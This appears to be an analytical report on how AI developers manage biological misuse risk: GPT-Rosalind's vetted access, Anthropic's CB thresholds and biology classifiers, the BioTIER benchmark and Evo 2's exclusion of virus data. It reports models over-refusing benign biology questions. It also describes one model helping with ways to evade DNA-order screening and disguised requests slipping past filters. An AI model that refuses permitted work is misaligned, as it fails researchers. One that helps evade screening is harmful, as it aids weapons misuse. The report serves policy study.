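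Fewer refusals may also help many customers more than the higher scores do. Suppose a virologist's questions resemble those on Labwork Bench, and the public version of GPT-5.5 blocks a fifth of them. She gets good answers to 80% × 55.8%, or about 45% of her questions. If GPT-Rosalind-5.5 blocks none, she gets good answers to 63%. Of that 18-point improvement, 11 points come from removing the blocks and 7 from greater ability. The 20% is invented, because OpenAI's card doesn't say how often either model refuses legitimate work. The card also doesn't say how reliably GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses weapons requests, which matters more now that the model's own refusals are the only thing that can stop an answer from reaching the user.

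SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's general models illustrate the concern. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, when tested without safeguards in the programming interface (API), occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biology classifiers off, sometimes replaced a high-risk DNA sequence with a harmless one but kept helping with ways to evade screening. SecureBio points out that the same help could transfer to a dangerous sequence, and that developers may switch classifiers off for trusted access. GPT-Rosalind may behave better than these models, but the published material doesn't show whether it does.

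Going without real-time blocking is defensible. Most of the blocked requests would come from scientists whose institutions OpenAI has already checked, and a biological project takes long enough that a reviewer might notice a problem before anyone gets hurt. Later review works less well if the user needs only one answer, because closing the account can't take back what the user has read.

### GPT-Rosalind-6 and Rosalind Biodefense

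OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has no section on Labwork Bench, so the close pairing of June is gone. It keeps the other three kinds of beneficial test, and it keeps ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and the virology questions under preparedness. The product page, OpenAI's *Rosalind*, still advertises a 19.6% increase in "performance per token" on Labwork Bench (a token is a small unit of text). That figure matches the June results, in which the score rose by 13% in relative terms and the model wrote 5% fewer tokens. The same calculation turns a 1.2-point gain in genomics into an advertised increase of 53.7%.

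Four new preparedness tests replace the tests of protein binding and DNA design. They cover the packaging of AAV capsids (the shells of a harmless virus that gene therapies use as a carrier), the function of the human protein SHP2, coronavirus entry into cells, and how bacterial viruses and plasmids (small loops of DNA) evolve together. Three of the four involve viruses, so they are closer to the feared misuse than the June tests. The capsid test would fit just as well under beneficial capabilities.

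Rosalind Biodefense extends access to government bodies and allied partners with approved public-health and biodefence missions. The intended uses listed in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* include early warning of outbreaks, response planning, diagnostics and development of medical countermeasures such as vaccines. OpenAI's longer-term plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, has five pillars, the first of which is equipping defenders through trusted access.

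The programme adds a benefit that a drug company's work doesn't provide, because better defences would reduce the harm from any attack, including one that used another developer's model. It also brings in some of the hardest requests to judge. OpenAI lists biological threat assessment among the approved uses, and a threat assessor has good reasons to ask about what an attacker would want to know. A filter based only on the question would block much of this work, so the case for judging the institution instead is strongest here.

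How much good GPT-Rosalind does will depend on the agencies. R&D World describes a US budget request that would cut $356 million from the federal office for health preparedness and end its hospital programme, while sparing work on medical countermeasures. Hospitals still need staff to carry out any outbreak plan that a model can help draft.

### Who gets left out

OpenAI has widened access in steps. In April it accepted only business customers in the United States. In June it opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, and *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* also announced an OpenAI-run workspace for qualified organisations without an enterprise account. The research preview ended in September. In October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories.

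The academic plan covers only laboratories at US universities and doesn't include the API, which researchers would need to build the model into their own software, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. A university group in Nairobi or São Paulo would have to qualify as an ordinary institutional customer. The requirement for "enterprise-grade security" helps show whether an organisation can control access, which is relevant to risk, but it also favours wealthy organisations. Meeting it is routine for Novo Nordisk, one of OpenAI's customers, but a serious expense for a small institute that studies a neglected disease.

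Researchers outside the programme can still use a plugin, open to everyone, that connects OpenAI's general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. On most of the June tests, GPT-5.5 was only a few points behind GPT-Rosalind. The loss is probably modest for a chemist or a geneticist, but a virologist loses more because her ordinary questions are the most likely to set off a public model's safeguards. OpenAI could reduce that loss by letting a university or public-health body vouch for small laboratories and host their access, so that each laboratory wouldn't need its own security department.

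### Misuse by insiders

OpenAI vets organisations but largely leaves them to choose which individuals use the model, so the safeguard is only as good as the customer's hiring and supervision. An outsider with a stolen password would look much the same as an employee.

Vetting greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse the model. In the previous section's invented release decision, trusted access cut the number of people with harmful intent from ten to an average of 0.1, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 100,000. That calculation assumed that the model would help everyone equally, but someone inside a biology company already has training, equipment and a plausible reason to order materials. If the model added ten times as much to this person's chance of success as to an average outsider's, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would rise to 1 in 10,000, the same as for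 public release with safeguards.

The insider might equally gain less than an outsider, because a skilled virologist needs less advice. The trials with novices can't show which is true for GPT-Rosalind, because its users are mostly trained scientists.

### Risk inside the programme

Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the vetting and monitoring work. In its June card, OpenAI doesn't say how many organisations or people had access, how many applicants it had turned down, or what share of use it could review. The company says its review process depends on how a customer has set up the model and what information is available to OpenAI. Drug companies guard their research closely, so some of the most capable users may be among the hardest to monitor.

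A count of confirmed misuse wouldn't be enough by itself, because zero cases could mean that nobody tried or that the monitors missed them. Testing the system directly would be more informative. With a few customers' consent, an independent evaluator could send realistic but harmless imitations of suspicious requests from their approved accounts and record how many OpenAI noticed, and how quickly. If reviewers caught 45 out of 50 within a day, dropping real-time blocking would look like a sensible trade-off, but if they caught only five, the programme would be relying almost entirely on customers not to misuse the model.

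## Claude and biology: public release with blocked topics

Anthropic releases its strongest general models to the public but blocks them from answering questions in parts of biology, whereas OpenAI keeps its specialised biology model for vetted organisations. Anthropic began doing this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and has since changed which test results it looks for and which questions it blocks.

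### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it didn't know whether the model was dangerous. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the safety framework then in force, a model crossed a threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, obtain and use a weapon of mass destruction. The company had to show that each new model was well below this threshold or else "act as though the model has surpassed" it.

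Anthropic couldn't show this for Opus 4. Part of the evidence was the two-day planning trial, in which people with the model scored much higher than people with only the internet. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with the model also had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic contrasts this with a similarly designed 2023 experiment, in which language models made no statistically significant difference. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company also ran LAB-Bench, the benchmark that includes ProtocolQA. FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to see whether models could help biologists, and its results were part of the evidence for restricting Opus 4.

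Anthropic described the decision as precautionary. Making a weapon takes much more than a written plan, and the company's laboratory pilot with eight people had found no sign of uplift. But under the 2025 rule, weak evidence led to stronger safeguards, which seems right when a mistake could be catastrophic. The drawback was that users would face the blocks even if the model had been harmless. Anthropic intended to block only a narrow class of information, yet Opus 4 refused more than half of SecureBio's questions on routine molecular biology.

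### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains them in plain terms:

- CB-1: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon.
- CB-2: the model could functionally replace the rare expert talent whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

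Someone at the CB-1 level lacks skills that thousands of scientists have, so a model's good score on a troubleshooting test is relevant at that level. A CB-2 project already has money and competent staff but lacks a few outstanding specialists, and a model could beat most virologists on VCT without being able to replace those specialists.

Anthropic narrowed the CB-2 threshold in May 2026. The commentator Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the earlier description covered significant help to threat actors in general, while the new one covers only substituting for scarce, world-leading expertise. Mowshowitz calls the new threshold strictly harder to pass and objects that Anthropic's system card presented the change as a clarification.

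The change in CB-2's wording soon mattered. In June, Anthropic (2026) placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, which closely resembles the old description of CB-2.

The narrower definition is defensible. Almost any good research assistant gives an expert team significant help, so the old wording might have put a model that saves a team a few weeks in the same class as one that provides the expertise of a top specialist the team lacks. But the new wording works only if a shortage of top specialists is the main obstacle to building a novel weapon. If ordinary delays and dead ends also stop such projects, a model could remove those obstacles and still fall below CB-2.

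Anthropic also seems to treat uncertainty differently at this level. In 2025, it put Opus 4 under the stronger rules because it could not rule out the danger. In September 2026, it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, even though it held that judgement "with some uncertainty".

### Why Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at CB-1

Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, 2026, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 puts it at CB-1, not CB-2, mainly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the biology tests, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

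Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.2 suggests what such weaknesses look like. Like its predecessors, that model made subtle but pervasive errors of judgement. It cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

Treating a weakness as disqualifying makes sense for CB-2, because a specialist has to be able to tell a promising idea from a stale one. An average score could hide this problem, since excellent recall can offset poor judgement. The argument is weaker if users can supply the judgement themselves. A team with one good senior scientist might discard the model's bad ideas and use the rest.

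A drug company would also care about the automated tests for CB-2. For Mythos 5.1, these tests included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether AAV capsids would package properly. OpenAI had presented a similar RNA test as evidence of GPT-Rosalind's usefulness. A separate chapter on capabilities in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model leads on most of the company's internal and partner life-science benchmarks, including protein design.

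### Mythos 5.2 and the chance of a sudden jump

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Much of the published evidence comes from an exercise in which teams used the model on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card:

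- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4.
- Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in the bacteriophage group and 14 in the rare-earth group thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No report, with this model or any earlier one, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

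The estimated time saved nearly doubled in under two months, while the best feasibility score stayed low. Anthropic concluded that the model is highly capable at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging novelty and which technical details matter. Such a model would be very useful to a legitimate laboratory but would need supervision.

The 15 days and the participants' answers are both opinions about what would have happened without the model, so neither measures uplift directly. Such opinions can mislead, as they did in the Boston trial, where the people without the models were the most convinced of the models' value.

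Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't reached CB-2, but expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' failures, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Mowshowitz also asks what higher number would have changed the decision.

Because errors compound, a moderate improvement in one skill can change outcomes a lot. If a project needs ten correct judgement calls, raising a model's accuracy on each from 80% to 95% raises the project's chance of success from about 11% to about 60%. A panel could therefore see most projects fail until shortly before most succeed. The improvement also needn't come from a new model, since users may find better ways to organise the work of an old one.

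Frequent retesting would help, but the exercises are hard to repeat because they require specialists both to take part and to grade. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the CB-2 judgement depends heavily on these human-intensive evaluations. Automated tests could fill the gaps between exercises if Anthropic first established which test scores correspond to a feasible plan. Anthropic could also publish in advance the feasibility score that would count as crossing the threshold.

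### From nearly all of biology to the dual-use parts

Anthropic's strongest models come in two configurations with the same weights. Fable is for the public, and Mythos has more permissive safeguards for vetted users. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detects a restricted question, the system sends it to a less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a "fallback". The user usually still gets an answer, so a fallback is less disruptive than a refusal, but a scientist who chose Fable for its ability in biology doesn't get that ability.

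Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions. That average includes everyone who uses the model for programming or writing, so a biologist could still encounter a fallback many times a day.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad block because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. Precision is difficult because some beneficial work can look like an attempt to do harm from the wording of the request alone. The company gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

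In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly for health questions, education and clinical work. Fable 5 still fell back for virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". So the leading life-science scores that the company later reported for Mythos 5.1 indicate little about what a biologist could get from the public version of the same model.

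### BioTIER: two scores for one filter

An 85% fall in fallbacks doesn't tell an outsider how many of the remaining ones are mistakes, or how many dangerous questions the new classifier lets through. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe a SecureBio benchmark that measures both kinds of error. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers:

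| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: narrow topics with the highest risk | 249 | No general users; biosecurity specialists after extra vetting |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology: benign, including harmless questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

The first score, BioTIER-refuse, is the share of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers that a model refuses. The second, BioTIER-permit, is the share of the 144 benign prompts that it answers. The researchers put each prompt to each model ten times. If no filter blocked the answer, three other models voted on whether it contained what the user had asked for. Nobody checked whether the answer was correct, so a low refuse score shows that a model readily gives out hazardous information, but not how much that information would help.

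The first round covered 52 models. In July 2026 Marshall and colleagues retested four of them.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, first run | Hazardous prompts refused, July | Benign prompts answered, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | – | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | – | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
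| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | – | 98–100% |

Claude models refused more hazardous prompts than the other models did, but also more benign ones. The benign prompts they refused were mostly in the themes closest to the boundary, such as harmless questions about virology or biosafety. Gemini 3.1 Pro's change is encouraging, because its refuse score rose by 28 points while its permit score moved by no more than about two. A developer can evidently make a model much safer with little effect on benign prompts if the model's refuse score starts low.

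A model with a high refuse score can still have a gap in what it refuses. One theme, which the researchers did not name, made up 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest Claude models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme.

One company's strictness also does little to stop someone who is willing to use other models. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. By the marginal-risk argument, Anthropic's blocks reduce risk only as far as Claude's answers would be better than those of more permissive models. Claude's answers probably would be better on hard questions, but BioTIER doesn't measure that.

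### The change in early November

SecureBio now runs the benchmark regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign prompts on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, while the model's refuse score stayed near 99%. Grok 4.7 also became more permissive over about a month, but mainly towards hazardous prompts. Its refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80%, while its permit score rose only slightly. In both cases the change came from API-level blocks, which suggests that the companies changed their filters and not the models.

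Opus 5.5 refused about 90 of the 144 benign prompts in October and about 62 in November, or about 28 fewer. Ten of the 24 benign themes are close to the boundary, so if the prompts are spread evenly across themes, about 60 of them are borderline. In that case, at least 30 of the prompts refused in October were ordinary biology, but nearly all of those refused in November could have been borderline.

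Even the improved score is 20 points below the lowest score in the first round. Anthropic reports in its card for Opus 5.5 that the model rarely refused benign requests. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic's standard tests cover its whole usage policy, while BioTIER covers only biology, much of it close to the blocked topics. BioTIER is more relevant to a biologist choosing a model.

### How a stricter filter moves both scores

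Suppose a classifier rates every prompt for hazard from 0 to 100 and blocks those above a cut-off. A small benchmark has 100 hazardous prompts and 100 benign ones, with these invented ratings:

| Rating | Hazardous prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0 | 50 |
| 21–40 | 1 | 25 |
| 41–60 | 4 | 15 |
| 61–80 | 15 | 8 |
| 81–100 | 80 | 2 |

Suppose also that a user who disguises a hazardous request can lower its rating by one band. The scores then depend on the cut-off as follows:

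| Block everything above | Hazardous refused | Disguised hazardous refused | Benign answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 0% | 98% |
| 60 | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| 40 | 99% | 95% | 75% |
| 20 | 100% | 99% | 50% |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 60 looks like a bargain, since it stops 15 more hazardous prompts at the cost of 8 benign ones. Lowering it from 40 to 20 stops one more and costs 25. Real traffic makes the last step look worse still, because benign questions vastly outnumber hazardous ones. If 100 of every million biology questions are hazardous, that step stops one more of them and blocks about 250,000 benign questions. (Most real questions are further from the boundary than a benchmark's, so the true number would be lower.)

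The scores on disguised prompts are the best argument for a strict filter. Going from 60 to 40 adds only 4 points to the ordinary refuse score but 15 points to the score on disguised requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some content that is very likely benign, as a safety margin, and it expects sophisticated attackers to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. BioTIER's prompts vary in directness, but the benchmark doesn't test determined attempts to get past a filter, so it probably understates the value of this margin.

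In Opus 5.5, the permit score rises a lot and the refuse score hardly moves, much as if the cut-off had been raised from 20 to 40. A better classifier would have the same effect on both scores by giving benign prompts lower ratings. Raising the cut-off makes it easier for disguised requests to get through, while better ratings don't necessarily do so. Anthropic's description of its August update, with new rules and retraining, is consistent with better ratings, and SecureBio quotes the company as having "continued to reduce false positives" since Fable 5.1. But the November scores can't confirm which change occurred.

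### What researchers with blocked work can do

The benign-answer score misses some of the refusals that hinder scientists. The 149 prompts in BioTIER's middle tier concern methods that many virologists use at work, but refusing them counts as correct when the user is a member of the public. A public model with perfect scores on both halves of BioTIER would therefore still refuse all of them.

The main route for these scientists is Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers vetted professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks on biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos through the programme, which the company had recently expanded. An institution could instead apply to OpenAI for GPT-Rosalind.

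Someone whose blocked question is plainly benign has easier options. The fallback answer may be good enough for a question about a blood test or a textbook method. Most of the other models in the first BioTIER round answered at least 98% of the benign prompts, so a rival model will usually answer, though perhaps less well. A laboratory with confidential data or ongoing needs can run an open-weight model on its own computers. It is also worth reporting the mistake to Anthropic, which has asked for such feedback and can use it to adjust the classifier.

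Verification can't be automatic for anyone with a laboratory job. A university post is good evidence that someone can use Claude's answers, but much weaker evidence of how they will use them. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That description doesn't establish what the scientists intended, and it would also fit much legitimate virology.

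## Evo 2: leaving virus data out of an open model

Evo 2 is a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Palo Alto. Developers of specialised biology models usually publish the weights, and Arc did so, along with the code and training data. Once the weights are public, a developer can't limit misuse by retraining a classifier, as Anthropic can, or by closing a customer's account, as OpenAI can. Arc therefore had to deal with the risk of misuse earlier, when it chose the training data.

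### What Evo 2 does for researchers

Evo 2 resembles a language model, but it predicts the next nucleotide (one of the four letters of DNA) instead of the next word. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that it was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes, ranging from bacteria to plants and humans. The trained model tends to give low probabilities to mutations that evolution has weeded out, so it can help identify harmful mutations without having been given labelled examples of disease. On BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, it was over 90% accurate at telling benign mutations from potentially harmful ones. Outside groups have since used it to study the genetics of Alzheimer's disease and of farm animals, according to Arc Institute's progress report *Evo 2*.

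The model can also write DNA. In a study published in August 2026, researchers gave Evo extra training on the relatives of a well-known bacteriophage, then made 285 of the genomes it proposed. Sixteen produced working viruses, which infect only bacteria. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics. Their novelty is open to dispute. In The New York Times (2026), the Oxford protein chemist Oliver Crook cautioned that the viruses are very similar to natural ones. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, compares the result to a language model trained on many copies of one famous poem that then paraphrases it.

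### A test on which a low score was the aim

Arc left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the researchers, told The New York Times. The exclusion covers far more than human pathogens, presumably because related viruses share much of their biology.

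To check the effect, the team measured how well Evo 2 modelled human viruses and made predictions about them. It also tried to get the model to generate proteins from disease-causing viruses. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, reports that the safety evaluation used ProteinGym, a benchmark that researchers normally use to show how good their models are. In this case the team hoped for a poor result, and got one. The figures below come from Arc Institute and from ScienceBlog's *DNA Has a Language*, an account of the Arc team's 2026 Nature paper. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a harmful mutation, above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

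| Task | Evo 2's result |
|---|---|
| Identifying harmful BRCA1 mutations | AUROC 0.95, using a classifier built on the model |
| Classifying genetic variants in farm animals | AUROC 0.92, or 0.84 on a harder version |
| Predictions about eukaryotic viruses | No better than chance on some tasks |
| Generating proteins of disease-causing viruses | "Effectively random" sequences |

A low score deserves more suspicion when the developer wants one. Someone who wants a high score has good reason to get the best out of a model, whereas a half-hearted test of hazardous abilities produces a reassuringly low score. One of Evo 2's co-authors runs the Stanford laboratory that helped with its safety work, so an independent attempt to find hidden ability would be stronger evidence. Testing generation separately was a good idea because *ViroBench* (2026), a comparison of 66 DNA and RNA models on viruses,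 found that models often assign high probabilities to structurally unsound sequences.

The scores also don't prove that the exclusion caused the weakness. Viruses evolve quickly and vary widely, so Evo 2 might have done badly on them even if it had been trained on them. Training a second Evo 2 with the viruses included would test this, but training the first took several months on more than 2,000 specialised chips.

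### The same model with and without viruses

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with smaller models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions of ESM-2, a family of protein models, with and without viral proteins. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, while the largest Evo 2 has 40 billion.

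One task was to rank mutations by their effect on a protein. The score is the correlation between the model's ranking and laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The table shows how much the score rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| Proteins tested | Rise with viral training data | Rise without it |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

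Models trained without viral data got 36% of the improvement on viral proteins and 99% of it on other proteins. On a second task, predicting which parts of a protein touch each other, the largest filtered model did 2.8 points worse on viral proteins and 0.6 points better on the rest. This is good evidence that a developer can remove much of a model's skill with viruses with almost no loss in its other work.

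The effect was uneven, though. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for six of the 31 viral tests but about half of the largest model's total loss in performance. On nine tests involving the family that includes influenza, the loss was close to zero. An average can therefore make an exclusion look more thorough than it is. Maiwald and colleagues also found that such exclusions do not last once a model's weights are public.

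### What vaccine and virus research lost

Vaccine designers want the ability that Arc tried to keep out of Evo 2. Knowing which mutations a virus can tolerate helps them aim a vaccine at the parts the virus can't easily change and prepare for likely variants. *ViroGym* (2026) scores models on 79 sets of laboratory measurements of viral mutations and checks whether the mutations a model ranks highest match those that became most common in the real world. A high score there is good for public health, even though Arc treated a low score on similar predictions as a safety benefit.

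A cancer geneticist who uses Evo 2 probably loses nothing from the exclusion of virus data. The model is much weaker for someone who studies HIV, and also for someone who studies a cassava virus, whose work poses little danger to anyone. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces a virology model, lists biosafety among the reasons the Evo and ESM models have been of limited use in the field.

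Other developers kept virus data in their training sets. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model of virus genomes and judges its risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models trained partly on human pathogens and argues that these models are less risky than Evo because they analyse sequences and don't write new ones. Analysing sequences is different from writing them, but a predictive model can still contribute to design. Arc used separate predictive models to steer Evo 2's designs for DNA in mouse cells.

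A model trained without virus data can still have at least one defensive use. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) found that the internal representations of ESM3-open, a protein model trained without viral sequences, still distinguish viral proteins from cellular ones, which could help with screening for viruses.

### Can anyone separate the hazardous part?

Leaving out virus data targets all of virology, useful as well as harmful. Two proposals are meant to separate the two more precisely.

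Pannu and colleagues would test biological models for a short list of "capabilities of concern", starting with those that could help someone create a pathogen able to cause a pandemic in people, animals or plants. One such capability is designing more transmissible variants of a pandemic virus. They prefer this to lists of named pathogens, which can't include organisms nobody has seen yet. Before testing, developers would decide which results are too risky and how they would respond, and evaluators would use harmless stand-ins where a real test would be dangerous. A virus model that showed none of the listed capabilities could then be released to everyone, so much of the research that a blanket exclusion hinders could go ahead.

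The listed abilities can also be useful. When the proposal came out in 2025, only one of its examples, designing viral variants that evade immunity, had been fully realised and validated in the laboratory. The study the proposal cited for this example was about forecasting how viruses escape immunity, which vaccine makers also need to do.

The other proposal is to control the data. At a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls to help keep AI from contributing to biological weapons. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, followed this with a proposal in Science in February. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, set out its five levels:

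| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approved uses, in a secure environment |
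| 4 | Changes that enhance such traits in potential pandemic viruses | Pre-screened users, in a secure environment |

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that the 100 researchers had endorsed the framework itself. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the group endorsed data controls in general, and they call their own levels preliminary. Common rules would still be an improvement, because developers now "make their best guess" about what to exclude, as Pannu told Axios. Arc guessed that it should exclude everything at level 1 and above.

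The controls would cover only new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already online. They also depend on the assumption that models learn dangerous skills mainly from data about what viruses do, and much less from sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. The ESM-2 results also weaken the assumption, because those models learned only from sequences and the viral sequences made a clear difference. If the trend continues in larger models, restricting the data at levels 3 and 4 will achieve less than the framework's designers hope.

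*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) argues against drawing any such line. Its example is a model that should not predict how to make a virus more virulent but should predict that a vaccine based on a modified virus is harmless. Nobody can identify in advance the data points that would prevent one prediction and preserve the other, so the main option is to exclude large amounts of data, which hinders research. The evidence so far supports this view, since Arc and Maiwald's team both removed whole groups of viruses.

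At the top levels, the framework distinguishes between users rather than between skills. Approved scientists would run their code in a secure environment and could not remove from it the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Vaccine research could continue under these rules, much as vetted laboratories can use GPT-Rosalind, but nobody could release the resulting models openly.

Even vetted access could be too slow in an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that this would have been hard in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, and vaccine makers were selecting candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to grant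 the exception before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. A better rule might lift restrictions automatically once a new virus is spreading among people, and let the panel decide whether to restore them.

### Arguments for open weights

Open release makes research easier to reproduce because anyone can rerun a published result on the same model. A company can change a hosted model at any time, as Anthropic seems to have done when Claude Opus 5.5's scores on BioTIER jumped within a week.

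The other main argument is access. A laboratory in a poor country can download Evo 2 without a contract or anyone's approval, and outsiders can adapt it. To study how DNA folds, one team used it to build a compact model that needs about 500 times less time and memory. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes using it defensively to screen mixed DNA samples for signs of biological threats.

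Free weights are of limited use to a poor laboratory because the full Evo 2 needs a lot of computing power. The National Academies note that many researchers lack the computing, data and training to use such models. These researchers might get more from a free website, which Arc also provides. A developer could let reviewers reproduce results by keeping fixed versions of a hosted model available to them. But both substitutes for free weights last only as long as someone pays for them, and neither would have helped the team that built the compact model much.

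People who doubt the danger have another argument for openness. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the biological tools of the time did not pose an immediate risk, partly because an attacker would still need materials, skills and a laboratory. That is a fair reason to release a model like Evo 2, but the developer can't reverse the release if that conclusion stops being true.

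Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, want evaluators to consider what a model could plausibly do with more biological data, as well as what it can do when tested. They would use the time before release for defensive work, such as updating DNA-order screening, and end the delay when that work is done. They also want public-health agencies and scientists from many countries to take part, because early access for a small circle would look like "a scientific hierarchy".

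Developers may eventually be able to produce models for both virologists and the public from one training run. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that concentrates hazardous knowledge in a small part of a model, which the developer can remove before release. Vetted users would get the complete model and everyone else the reduced one. Researchers have tried this on language models of up to 5 billion parameters, an eighth the size of Evo 2. Before a developer relies on it for an open release, someone would need to show that removing the knowledge this way lasts longer than excluding the data does.

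## Claude Mythos Preview: limiting access to a model that finds software flaws

Arc limited what Evo 2 learned about viruses by leaving their genomes out of its training data. Anthropic had no comparable option for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it announced on April 7, 2026, because the model's skill at attacking software came from its skill at writing code. Anthropic instead withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations, hoping they could fix the most serious flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model.

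### How coding skill became hacking skill

Finding a security flaw requires reading a program, working out what its author assumed, and thinking of an input that breaks that assumption. Fixing the flaw takes the same understanding, plus a change that restores the assumption without damaging anything else. Writing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of a flaw, also starts from that understanding and adds a chain of steps leading to an outcome such as control of the machine. Programmers practice most of these skills in ordinary debugging.

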